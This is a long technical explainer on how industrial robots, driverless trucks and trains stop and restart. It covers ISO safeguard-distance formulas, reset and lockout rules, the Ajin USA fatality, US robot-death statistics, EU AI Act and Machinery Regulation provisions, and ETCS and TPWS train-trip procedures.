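After a category 2 stop, the arm stays powered while the safety controller checks that it does not move. This state is now called monitored standstill, and was formerly called "safety-rated monitored stop". ISO's 2016 technical specification *Robots and robotic devices* listed it as one of four forms of collaborative operation, alongside hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Part 1 now lists it as a general safety function and keeps only the other three as types of collaboration.

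| Function | Trigger | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person | Off |
| Protective stop | A safeguard | Off, or on with monitoring |
| Normal stop | An operator ending work | Off |
| Monitored standstill | Follows a controlled stop | On, with monitoring |

The new editions also avoid the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, collaboration is a property of the application. A light, slow arm is still dangerous to work beside if it is holding a knife. ISO's *Robotics* defines a collaborative task as the part of the robot's sequence during which the operator and the robot application are in the same safeguarded space.

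Monitored standstill allows the simplest form of shared work. The robot stops before the worker enters the space and stays still while the worker is inside. According to Robotics Center's short glossary entry *Safety-Rated Monitored Stop*, the robot can resume when the worker leaves. This requires sensors that can reliably detect whether anyone is still there.

### Why an emergency stop does not replace a guard

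An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it. A worker who is trapped alone may not be able to reach it. If a robot tool is moving towards a worker at 1.5 m/s, and a colleague needs one second to understand what is happening and another to reach the button, the tool travels 3 metres before it begins to brake. A light curtain and its controller might respond in 0.1 seconds, during which the tool would move 15 cm.

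For this reason Leuze ranks the emergency stop below technical safeguards and design changes. An earlier edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 1996) prohibited using an emergency stop "as a substitute for safeguarding measures" and described it as a backup, for instance when something else fails. According to the summary in ISO (2015), the current edition describes it as complementary to other protective measures and exempts machines on which it would not reduce the risk.

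Robot standards set a higher default reliability for the protective stop than for the emergency stop. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions in performance levels from a, the lowest, to e. IBF Solutions reports a default of level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop. Level c permits fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level d fewer than one. Both functions are mandatory. A designer may depart from the default levels only after a more thorough risk assessment.

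According to Leuze, an emergency stop must be available in every operating mode, take priority over all other control functions and act as fast as possible without creating new dangers. The last condition can be difficult to meet, because stopping an arm that has pinned a worker against a post may leave the worker trapped under the same pressure. ISO 10218-1 therefore has a section on moving the robot without drive power, which rescuers may need to do to push the arm away.

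### How far away a safeguard has to be

A light curtain protects nobody if it is so close to the robot that a person can reach the moving arm before it stops. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance between the safeguard and the hazard zone, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the overall response time, and C is an allowance for how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before it triggers.

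A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres during a response time of 0.5 seconds. The allowance C is added to this distance. For a light curtain that detects objects 30 mm across, the 2010 edition sets C at 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm, so the curtain must be at least 928 mm from the hazard. A coarser curtain that detects only objects of 50 mm or more needs an allowance of 850 mm, because a hand and forearm can pass between the beams. The minimum distance is then 1,650 mm for the same response time.

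The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has changed the terms. C is now D<sub>DS</sub>, the "reaching distance associated with a protective device". The new formula, which Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* sets out, is

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

Z is a supplement that depends on the application and covers factors such as measurement uncertainty, reflections and brakes that lose torque with age. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, designers now calculate the reaching distance for reaching over, through and under the protective field, and use the largest value.

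However, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and it states that only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. A robot cell built to the new robot standard therefore still follows the old formula, unless the designer chooses to go further. A cautious designer could calculate both distances and use the larger one.

K is 2,000 mm/s for hands and arms and 1,600 mm/s for walking. If the calculation with 2,000 mm/s gives more than 500 mm, the designer may repeat it with 1,600 mm/s, but the distance must be at least 500 mm. With a response time of 0.28 seconds and no supplements, the two calculations give 560 mm and 448 mm, so the required distance is 500 mm.

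The approach speeds in ISO 13855 do not cover running, jumping or falling, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over. A person running at 4 m/s covers 2 metres in half a second, which is more than either distance calculated above. ISO describes its approach speeds as proven in practical experience, but a factory where people often hurry may need more space or a physical barrier.

Distance alone is an impractical way to protect people from a machine that takes a long time to stop. A person can walk 3.2 metres in the two seconds that a large machine may need. Designers usually fit a lock that keeps the gate shut until the machine has stopped, rather than placing an unlocked gate that far away.

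The 2024 edition also covers hazards that move towards the person during the stop, such as a driverless factory transporter. Suppose the transporter travels at 1 m/s, responds after 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds. It covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking. In the same 0.6 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 metres. The sensor therefore has to detect the person at least 1.31 metres away, before any supplements are added.

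In speed and separation monitoring, the controller slows the robot as a person approaches, which shortens the stopping distance, and stops it if the person comes too close. Power and force limiting instead permits contact within force and pressure limits, which depend partly on whether the robot pushes a body part aside or clamps it.

### Measuring the stopping time

The formula's result is only as accurate as the value of T. T is the total time from when the safeguard triggers until the machine reaches the intended reduction in risk, normally standstill. It includes the response times of the sensor and controller as well as the braking time. For example, 0.08 seconds for the electronics, 0.38 seconds for braking and a tolerance of 0.04 seconds add up to the 0.5 seconds used above.

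The braking time depends on how fast the arm is moving and how much it carries. For a joint that turns about a vertical axis, with a constant braking torque,

t = J × ω ÷ M

where J is the moment of inertia, ω the rotational speed and M the braking torque. The moment of inertia describes how strongly a body resists a change in its rotation, and it grows with the square of the distance between the mass and the axis. A load of 10 kg held 1.5 metres from the axis adds 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 kg m².

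In this example, which uses invented figures, an arm's own moment of inertia is 20 kg m², its braking torque is 150 N m and its top speed is 1.5 radians per second.

| Load at 1.5 m | Speed | Braking time | Tool travel while braking | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | 0.10 s | 0.06 m | 0.16 m |
| None | Full | 0.20 s | 0.23 m | 0.32 m |
| 10 kg | Half | 0.21 s | 0.12 m | 0.34 m |
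| 10 kg | Full | 0.43 s | 0.48 m | 0.68 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the braking time and quadruples the distance the tool travels while braking. If an engineer positioned the safeguard using measurements of this robot at full speed but without its load, the safeguard would be 36 cm too close. On joints that lift and lower, the brakes also have to work against the weight of a descending arm.

ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Pilz explains that engineers measuring response time under ISO 13855 use the highest of ten measurements, since an average would put the safeguard too close for the slower stops. The result becomes outdated as the brakes wear, or when a factory fits a heavier gripper or raises the speed to increase output. If wear reduced the braking torque in the example by a fifth, the loaded arm would need 0.53 seconds to stop at full speed,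 and a person could walk 17 cm further before it stopped.

A robot can also have safety functions that limit its stopping time or distance. They keep the robot slow enough to stop within a set limit, so the position of the safeguard depends less on which program the robot is running.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

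The provision does not specify a stop category or maximum stopping time, or define a safe state. It also has no rule on restarting, so it leaves open who may end the stop and what they must check first. The Machinery Regulation is much more specific on these points. Interrupting an AI system does not necessarily stop the machine it controls. If a vision program halts, a robot arm may carry on with its last command unless the safety controller responds to the missing signal with a protective stop.

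Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles or trains, which the Act leaves to their own approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The 2024 text did apply the article directly to AI safety components in machinery that needs an independent assessment. The European Union amended the Act in 2026, so a robot manufacturer would need to check whether this is still the case.

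The amendment also postponed the requirement for high-risk systems. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

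## Reset and restart of industrial robots

ISO 13849-1 has a rule on ending a stop, which the AI Act lacks. After a safeguard has stopped a machine, the controller must maintain the stop until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment requires it, a person must also confirm the end of the stop by hand, which is called a manual reset.

### What each condition prevents

Closing the gate of a robot cell restores the safeguard but must not end the stop. Otherwise someone could close the gate while a worker was still inside, and the robot would resume.

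A person must reset the cell deliberately, using a separate, manually operated device. The control software therefore cannot reset the cell by itself, and a worker is less likely to reset it by accident while using another control.

The controller may accept the reset only if all safety functions and safeguards are working. If the switch on a second gate had failed and the controller accepted the reset anyway, production would resume, and the next person to open that gate would walk up to a moving robot.

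Pressing reset does not move the robot, so an operator who then hears a colleague call from inside the cell can still decide not to press start.

Careless programming can allow a reset to restart the robot. If the ordinary control program keeps requesting movement while the safety controller holds the robot still, the robot starts as soon as the reset restores the safety output. Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, which documents a software block for safety controllers, makes users responsible for the restart behaviour and warns that they may have to add a start command after the reset.

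The parts that carry out the reset must also be reliable enough not to weaken the safeguard. For example, a reset circuit that often failed dangerously would undermine a gate function with performance level d, even if the gate switch was reliable.

### A jammed button, a short circuit and a stray pulse

A reset button typically closes a contact, which sends a voltage to the controller. If the controller responded to the voltage alone, a button that jammed or was taped down by a worker would reset the cell every time the gate closed. The controller therefore has to respond to a change in the signal. The 2006 and 2015 editions of ISO 13849-1 specify that the reset takes effect when the person releases the button.

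Engineers have disagreed about whether a reset must be triggered by releasing the button rather than pressing it. DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), an information sheet from the German accident insurers, compares how the two designs behave when a fault occurs. The table shows the results for faults that occur while the controller is waiting for a reset.

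| Fault | Reset on pressing | Reset on release |
|---|---|---|
| Button sticks when pressed | One reset; the fault shows at the next stop if the controller checks for it | No reset, unless the button comes loose |
| Short circuit to the power supply | Unwanted reset | No reset, unless a second fault ends the signal |
| Broken wire or contact that does not close | No reset | No reset |
| Brief interference pulse | Possible unwanted reset | Possible unwanted reset |

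Reset on release can hide a fault, although it looks safer in the table. If the button sticks when pressed, nothing happens, and the operator may step through a light curtain to look for the cause. Once the operator is past the beams, the curtain is clear again. If the button then springs back, the controller treats the release as a reset, and only the need for a separate start command keeps the robot from moving.

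DGUV concludes that both designs stay safe after one fault, but that neither reveals every fault before another can occur. It considers evaluating the signal change properly and checking for faults more important than whether the controller responds to the press or the release of the button. A controller can also reset when the operator presses the button and then wait for the release before it permits a start, which reveals a jammed button immediately.

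The PLCnext documentation describes a reset when the button is released, while Schneider Electric notes that its block resets when the button is pressed, contrary to the wording of the standard.

Manufacturers can largely exclude short circuits by protecting the cable. DGUV calls for hardware or software filters against interference, which the manufacturer can verify by testing at higher interference levels than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1:2023* (2023) reports that the current edition adds provisions on immunity to electromagnetic interference and on safety software. The new edition also reorganises the text, so designers who work from an older clause should check it against the new one.

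### A person the operator cannot see

The reset device must be outside the danger zone, in a place with a clear view of the zone. Operators have to leave the cell to press the button, so they cannot be next to the robot when the stop ends. The view lets them check that nobody else is inside before they press it.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes the country's first robot-related death, at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm struck a worker and kept working, and colleagues did not find the victim for another 30 minutes. The space behind a robot is particularly dangerous because the machine blocks the view. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) recounts a death in Michigan in 1984, in which a robot pinned a die-cast operator between its rear end and a safety pole. The operator had entered without shutting off the power, so no reset was involved,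 but someone at the gate could easily miss a person standing in the same spot.

A light curtain at the entrance detects a worker only while they interrupt its beams, so it does not detect someone who has already stepped through. DGUV therefore considers a manual reset necessary in practice for light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats that people can get behind, and for gates with a switch.

If the operator cannot see the whole zone, ISO 13849-1 requires a special reset procedure. In one solution, the operator walks to the hidden part of the cell, checks it, presses a button there, leaves, and presses a second button outside within a set time.

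If the inner button is 8 metres from the gate, a person walking at 1.6 m/s needs 5 seconds to reach the gate and perhaps 4 more to close it and press the outer button, so a time limit of 15 seconds leaves some margin. With a limit of two minutes, the operator could stop to talk to somebody while a colleague went back in for a forgotten tool. A colleague could also enter within the 15-second limit, because the gate is open while the operator walks towards it. The procedure proves that somebody went to the hidden area, but not that this person looked around properly or that nobody entered afterwards.

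Alternatively, sensors can monitor the inside of the cell and keep the robot stopped while anybody is there. According to DGUV, the risk assessment may then show that a manual reset is unnecessary.

### When a robot or truck may restart by itself

ABB's *SF_OutControl*, the documentation of a software block for safety outputs, quotes the general rule that a machine may restart automatically only if a hazardous situation cannot exist. A sensor that covers most of the cell does not meet this condition if a person can stand in the uncovered part.

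Robots that share a space with workers can restart without anyone pressing a button if their sensors cover the whole space. They can do so after a monitored standstill, or in speed and separation monitoring once the person is far enough away again.

Requiring a reset after each of these stops would take time and might not make anybody safer. If a worker places a part in a fixture once a minute, an eight-hour shift has 480 stops. At 4 seconds each, the resets would take 32 minutes. A person who presses the same button 480 times a day is also unlikely to look carefully each time.

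Driverless factory trucks often stop for pedestrians, usually with no operator nearby. ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for these trucks, lets them restart automatically after an obstacle clears. A delay before the restart prevents the truck from moving off into the next person. If two people walk 2 metres apart at 1.6 m/s across a detection field 1.2 metres wide, the field is empty for only half a second between them. Without a delay, the truck would start in that gap and have to brake almost immediately. A two-second delay would keep it still until both people had passed.

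A warning helps people whom the sensors do not detect. A person who takes one second to react and has to walk 3 metres to get clear needs about 2.9 seconds, so a two-second warning would be too short. Neither the general rule nor the Machinery Regulation specifies how long the delay or the warning should last. Designers have to take these times from the standard for the type of machine or calculate them from the layout of the site.

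A delay and a warning give little protection to somebody who is working on the truck. Layne mentions a laser-guided forklift that reactivated and crushed a worker who was trying to remove debris from it. A truck whose sensors face the direction of travel may detect no obstacle while a person is bent over its forks. Anyone who clears a jam or touches the load should therefore switch the truck off first.

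The following table summarises who or what usually ends each kind of stop.

| Cause of the stop | What has to happen before movement |
|---|---|
| Worker enters a fully monitored shared space | The space clears |
| Pedestrian crosses a driverless truck's path | The path clears, and any delay and warning end |
| Worker passes a gate or curtain into a cell without monitoring | Manual reset, then start |
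| Somebody presses the emergency stop | Inspection, reset by hand, then start |
| A safety function fails | Repair, reset, then start |
| Workers clean or repair a machine | Every worker removes a personal lock, then reset and start |

### Restart and remote supervision under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation's rule on deliberate restarts and its exception for automatic mode also apply to significant changes in operating conditions, such as an increase in speed. A robot running at a safe, reduced speed during set-up must not switch to full speed unless somebody deliberately operates a control, or the robot is in automatic mode and can make the change without creating a hazard.

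For autonomous mobile machinery, the regulation adds requirements on the supervisory function, which links the machine to a person supervising it from a distance. This function may let the supervisor only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. As with the remote restart described earlier, the supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, and the protective devices must be working.

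The link must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, and alert them to dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

A control room can meet these requirements with cameras. But if a driverless transporter stops in an aisle because its front scanner has failed, the supervisor must not restart it remotely, even with a clear camera picture, because a protective device is out of order. Somebody has to go to the machine. The same applies if the scanner works but the camera is too dirty to show the working area. The regulation does not limit how many machines one supervisor may watch, so the operator of a large fleet has to work out how many a person can supervise properly.

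The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text (IBF Solutions). Murphy (2026) explains in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* that the regulation is directly applicable, unlike the directive it replaces. The directive has rules on restarting similar to the regulation's, but none on supervising autonomous mobile machinery. Machines that manufacturers place on the market under the directive before the regulation applies may stay on sale.

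The European Union has since amended the regulation without moving this date. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is meant to better integrate the requirements of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cites a vision system that detects people as an example of a device to which both laws could apply. If a robot restarts automatically when such a system detects no one in the cell, an image recognition error can start the robot next to a person.

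### Lockout

Every reset described so far depends on a person or device outside the danger zone correctly determining whether anyone is inside. With lockout, the people inside control the release. A worker disconnects the machine from its energy supply, padlocks the disconnecting device so that nobody can switch the machine back on, and keeps the key. If several people go in, each adds a lock. The energy stays off until the last person has come out and removed their lock.

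In the United States, Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard 29 CFR 1910.147 requires workers to lock out machines during servicing and maintenance if a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Cleaning, unjamming and changing tools count as servicing if they expose a worker to that danger. Employers must write procedures, make sure workers use them, and provide the locks. Workers must shut the machine down in an orderly way and then attach their locks to each device that isolates it from an energy source.

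An isolating device, such as a main switch, physically interrupts the energy supply. The standard does not accept push buttons and selector switches as isolating devices because they only send a signal to a controller. The Machinery Regulation also requires machines to have isolators, which must be lockable if reconnecting the supply could endanger anyone.

A worker must also deal with stored energy, since a raised arm can fall and a cylinder can move under trapped air pressure even when the main switch is off.

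Lockout does not depend on sensors or on a view into the cell, and it works whatever the cause of an attempted restart. Its weakness is the time it takes. At the Ajin plant described below, an operator testified that changing a robot's welding tips took three to four minutes with lockout and one to two without. Another operator changed tips four or five times a day. Skipping lockout seems harmless as long as no robot moves, and it saves about ten minutes a day for a worker who makes five changes and saves two minutes on each.

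### The death of Regina Elsea

Regina Elsea, aged 20, had worked for about three months as a machine operator at Joon LLC (trading as Ajin USA), a car parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the robot cells. In *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a judge of OSHRC, the commission that hears challenges to OSHA citations, used security camera footage and testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

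Such faults were routine. Welding dust settled on the sensors that detect parts, and operators went into the cells to wipe the sensors clean. Ajin had a written seven-step procedure for this. The worker first put the robots on hold and in manual mode at a control panel. The worker then pulled out a safety plug at the gate at the back of the cell, which opened an electrical interlock and deactivated the robots. A padlock through a metal plate kept the gate from closing. Everyone who entered had to add a personal lock, even if others were already there.

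Nobody hung a lock on the gate that day. A group that included two supervisors entered the cell through the front gate, and Elsea followed a little over a minute later. Within about ten seconds, a robot started up and struck her while she stood half a metre from her supervisor. The arm pinned her against another machine, and she died in hospital the next morning.

Nobody in the cell had applied a personal lock. The supervisor conceded that a lock from any one of them would have kept the robot from moving, and Ajin made a similar admission when it pleaded guilty in the criminal case. A light curtain protected part of the front of the cell, but the sensor Elsea was trying to clear was out of reach from there, and no light curtain covered the place where she stood.

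The decision does not identify what set the robot moving. Clearing a sensor fault can itself let a waiting program continue, but the decision does not establish that this happened. Knowing the cause would help in designing the controls, but the lock would have held the gate open and the robots off whatever the cause.

The decision also does not settle whether a gate interlock was an adequate way to isolate the robots' energy. OSHA charged that supervisors let people ignore the written procedure, but did not challenge the procedure itself.

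In principle, personal locks provide a lot of redundancy. The U.S. Department of Labor (2016) reported that Elsea went in with three co-workers. If each of four people forgets a lock one time in ten, independently of the others, all four forget only once in 10,000 entries. At Ajin the omissions were not independent, because workers throughout the plant had got used to working without locks. This was a common-cause failure, so adding more workers with the same habit would not have helped.

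There is ample evidence that employees habitually skipped lockout. In October 2014, a general manager warned colleagues by email that employees were doing so and that some managers condoned it. Two more warnings followed, the last six weeks before the accident. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports at least five entries without lockout in the 15 minutes before Elsea's injury, all in the presence of supervisors. In two other instances, the supervisors themselves entered without lockout. The judge remarked that nobody in the footage hesitated or checked whether a supervisor was watching.

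Some workers also testified that locks had been scarce. One had to share a lock with a colleague, which defeats the purpose of a personal lock if both are inside. Ajin ordered several hundred locks after the accident. The judge still dismissed the charge that Ajin had failed to supply locks, because the company's records showed that some of the workers concerned had received them and OSHA could not prove who lacked one on the day of the accident.

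In the criminal case, a federal court fined Ajin $500,000, the legal maximum. It also ordered $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate and three years of probation under a safety plan, with an outside auditor and weekly lockout inspections.

The civil case has taken much longer. OSHA had proposed penalties of about $2.5 million. In February 2023 the judge upheld most of the citations. The penalties total about $1.33 million, including those that Ajin no longer contested. The commission then decided to review the ruling. OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on May 31, 2026* (2026) still lists the case as pending, nearly ten years after the accident.

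### Robot-related deaths in the United States

Layne's study is the most detailed count of such deaths. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), used a national census of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017. The census draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government investigations, and includes a short description of each death. Because it had no separate code for robots, Layne searched the descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "autonomous", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

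Layne found 41 deaths:

- In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power.
- The robot was stationary, meaning fixed in place, in 34 cases and mobile in seven.
- Maintenance was under way in 24 cases. In 12 of these, workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.
- Vehicle and other transport equipment makers accounted for 12 cases, more than any other branch of manufacturing.

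Elsea's death closely fits this pattern. For conventional robots in cells, Layne recommends enforcing the guarded areas and, for non-routine work, shutting off all power and locking it out.

The true number of deaths is probably higher, because the search could find only cases whose description used one of the chosen words. Layne names others that might have helped, such as "manipulator". Maintenance is mentioned in 42 per cent of cases from 1992 to 2004 and in 73 per cent from 2005 to 2017, but this increase may only reflect better records, as the descriptions became longer over the years. Some descriptions may have left maintenance out, so 24 is a minimum for deaths during maintenance.

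An earlier NIOSH announcement gave a higher figure, 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, although it covered two fewer years. Layne counted only cases he could confirm from the description, which may explain part of the difference. The difference also shows how much the total depends on what counts as a robot.

The study found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell. However, the installation figures are not for the United States alone, and the study gives no death rate and has no data on how many people worked near robots or for how long.

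Layne's data end in 2017, and most of the deaths appear to have involved conventional industrial robots, so the data provide little evidence about robots that restart automatically beside people. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyzes severe injuries that workers survived, using reports to OSHA. It finds a need for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, and it identifies finger amputations as an injury to reduce. A sensor that only checks whether a whole person has left the cell could miss a hand in the gripper, so a robot should not restart on that signal alone if a worker can still reach in.

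## Enforced braking on trains and permission to move again

With lockout, the people in danger hold the keys to the machine. On a railway, a stopped train often endangers people on other trains, whom its driver cannot see, so the driver needs the signaller's permission to move again. Equipment enforces some of the conditions for moving, and the others depend on staff following the rule book.

### Movement authority and the braking curve

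Every movement authority has an end of authority. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) defines this as the location to which the train may move and where its target speed is zero.

The authority can come from a lineside signal, a display in the cab, or a signaller's spoken or written instruction. *End of authority passed without permission*, a definition the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) takes from a 2025 regulation, covers all of these, as well as stop boards and hand signals. Equipment can enforce only the limits in its data. If a signaller tells a driver by radio to stop at a certain bridge and nobody enters this into the system, stopping there depends entirely on the driver.

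The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises trains according to a common European specification. In level 1, transponders on the track pass the authority to the train. In level 2, a computer called the radio block centre sends it by radio. A computer on the train compares the train's speed with a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time. With a constant deceleration a and a remaining distance d, this speed is

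v = √(2 × a × d)

Brakes take time to build up their full force, so the computer has to act earlier. If the delay is t, it must apply the emergency brake when the remaining distance is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

The following table uses a deceleration of 1 m/s² and a delay of 4 seconds.

| Speed | Distance needed with full braking | Distance at which the computer must intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 652 m | 797 m |
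| 100 km/h | 386 m | 497 m |
| 60 km/h | 139 m | 206 m |
| 30 km/h | 35 m | 68 m |

In ETCS, the two curves are called "emergency brake deceleration" and "emergency brake intervention". Both appear in *A Subset of Requirements for Benchmarking of Tools*, from openETCS, a project on open-source software for the system. The real calculation also allows for gradients, errors in the measured position, and a train that is still accelerating when the computer intervenes.

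The computer warns the driver first, so a driver who slows down in time never triggers the emergency brake. If the computer brakes the train before the end of authority, the authority remains valid and the driver can continue once the brakes release.

The curve's accuracy depends on the braking figures used to calculate it. If wet leaves on the rails reduce the deceleration from 1 to 0.7 m/s², the train in the first row passes its limit at about 71 km/h and stops roughly 280 metres beyond it. Incorrect brake data for the train would have the same effect.

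### How a train passes its limit

Slippery rails can cause a train to pass its end of authority. A driver can also misjudge the approach and pass it when ETCS permits a low constant speed over the last stretch. ETCS can permit this speed because the measured position is never exact, and a speed limit that fell to zero would stop many trains well short of the signal.

The limit can also move towards the train. In *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026), from the European rail research partnership Europe's Rail, a signaller who learns of a danger on the line shortens the movement authority (MA) of an approaching train so that it stops before that place. An emergency stop order, by contrast, brakes the train with maximum force until it stands still, even if that leaves it in a tunnel, according to the ETF glossary. The Europe's Rail work excludes trains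 running without a movement authority, because they have none to shorten. It also leaves automatic selection of the trains at risk to a separate project, so the signaller has to know which trains to stop.

### A train trip in ETCS

An ETCS train "trips" when it passes its end of authority. The technical specification is SUBSET-026, which ERA lists in version 4.0.0. *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*, a chapter of the driver's handbook that ERA published under its earlier name, European Railway Agency, describes the procedure from the driver's perspective.

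First, the equipment switches to trip mode and applies the emergency brake. Other dangerous events, such as certain emergency stop orders, can also cause a trip. In this mode, the driver is not responsible for the train's movement, but must assume that the situation is dangerous and do everything necessary to avoid or reduce its effects. This could include warning other trains by radio. Closing the driver's desk, which normally ends a driver's session, does not cancel the trip.

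Once the train has stopped, a symbol flashes on the display and the driver acknowledges the trip. Drivers acknowledge warnings many times on an ordinary journey, so if the system accepted the acknowledgement any earlier, a driver pressing the button out of habit could release the brakes of a moving train. The acknowledgement shows that somebody in the cab has responded, but not that the line ahead is clear.

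In levels 1 and 2, the equipment then enters post-trip mode and releases the emergency brake command, so the driver has to keep the train still with the ordinary brakes. The mode allows a short reverse movement in an emergency. For example, if the front of the train has stopped 10 metres inside a junction and another train is approaching, moving back 15 metres could prevent a collision. The driver may decide to reverse without asking by radio first, because waiting for an answer could take too long.

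Reversing can be dangerous because another train may be close behind, so each country sets a maximum reversing distance. The equipment applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. The driver must report to the signaller as soon as the train has stopped again.

To run forwards, the driver needs "European Instruction 2" from the signaller, a formal permission to continue after a trip. If the train does not need to move, the signaller issues Instruction 3, and the driver keeps it standing and ends its mission in the system. With permission to continue, the driver selects "Start" on the display. The equipment enables this button in post-trip mode only under these conditions:

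- The train is at standstill.
- The train data are valid. Without them, the computer could not calculate a reliable braking curve.
- A communication session exists.
- No emergency stop is still pending on board. A driver therefore cannot use Start to escape from an emergency stop order.

The button works the same whether or not the signaller has issued Instruction 2, which is a message between two people.

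The next step after Start depends on the level. In level 2, the radio block centre may send a new movement authority, which automatically returns the train to full supervision. The centre can send this authority only when the signalling has set and locked a route for the train. It may instead offer a more limited mode, such as "on sight", in which the driver must be ready to stop short of an obstruction.

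In level 1, pressing Start brings up a proposal to enter "staff responsible" mode, which the driver has to acknowledge. The equipment still limits the speed, but the driver is responsible for checking that the track is clear and the points are correctly set. A driver without Instruction 2 could press Start, acknowledge the mode and move off. The level 1 equipment has no equivalent of the second check that a new authority from the radio block centre provides in level 2.

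The newest version of ETCS adds another option in level 2, supervised shunting. To continue in this mode, the train needs reliable information about its own length and a connection to a radio block centre that can supervise the movement.

### Override and isolation

A train cannot receive a new authority if the radio link has failed. If a communication error appears during the procedure, the driver must tell the signaller and follow the rules for passing an end of authority. These rules involve the override function, which lets a train pass the limit without tripping again. The signaller's check replaces the technical protection that the override removes at that point.

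Britain has separate forms for these permissions. RSSB (2026), which publishes the British railway Rule Book, lists Written Order 01 for starting in staff responsible mode or passing an end of authority, and Written Order 02 for proceeding after a trip. A written form helps because the driver and signaller often cannot see each other or the same piece of track. When the driver reads the order back, the signaller can notice if they are talking about different signals.

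Post-trip mode exists only in levels 1 and 2. On a line without ETCS, a tripped train with valid data changes to the mode for unequipped or nationally equipped track as soon as the driver acknowledges the trip. The driver can also isolate the on-board equipment, which takes it out of use. Isolation is necessary because a defective computer could otherwise block a line for hours, but it also allows a determined driver to bypass any part of the trip procedure.

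### Britain's Train Protection and Warning System

Much of Britain's network has simpler equipment. The automatic warning system (AWS) sounds a horn as the train approaches a signal that is not green. According to the *AWS & TPWS Handbook* (2015), AWS applies the emergency brake if the driver does not acknowledge the horn within two to three seconds. A driver who acknowledges it can still pass a red signal.

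In the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), transmitters between the rails are active when a signal is red, and a train that runs over them brakes automatically. Another pair of transmitters on the approach can check the train's speed. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out, the brakes apply. With a one-second timer and transmitters 20 metres apart, any train faster than 20 m/s (72 km/h) triggers the brakes.

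TPWS checks the train's speed at individual points, whereas ETCS supervises it continuously. A driver could pass the speed check at 70 km/h, fail to brake and reach the red signal at the same speed. If the train then braked at 1 m/s², it would stop about 190 metres past the signal, possibly on a junction. TPWS also does not cover every signal. Regulations require it at places such as signals that protect junctions, but not at places such as signals on plain line, according to a report on the system by ORR, Britain's rail regulator.

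After the stop, the driver can reset the brake from the cab. A rule is meant to keep the driver from then continuing, but no equipment prevents it, and some drivers have reset the brake and driven on.

RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026), in force since 6 June, requires drivers to check the cab indications at once if their train has been stopped by a brake application they did not make. If AWS, TPWS or ETCS caused the stop, the driver must contact the signaller immediately, unless TPWS stopped the train on the approach to buffer stops. This exception makes sense because the track ends there, so no other train can be beyond the buffers.

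If the protection systems did not cause the stop, the driver must find out whether the guard or a passenger applied the brakes. If neither did, the driver checks that the train is complete, because a broken coupling opens the brake pipe and stops both parts of the train. The driver must assume that the train has divided if the tail lamp is missing or the brake pipe is open at the rear. The driver and the signaller agree on how to find out whether it has divided and whether it obstructs another line. A quick reset would be particularly dangerous if the train has divided, because the driver could leave vehicles behind on the track.

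### When the driver has the better view

The signaller decides whether the train may continue, but the driver sometimes knows more about the state of the line. After a road vehicle hits a bridge over the railway, the signaller may ask the driver of an approaching train to inspect the bridge. The driver stops before it, looks for damage and debris, and reports whether the line appears safe. If there is no obvious damage or debris, the train may pass under the bridge at up to 5 mph (10 km/h).

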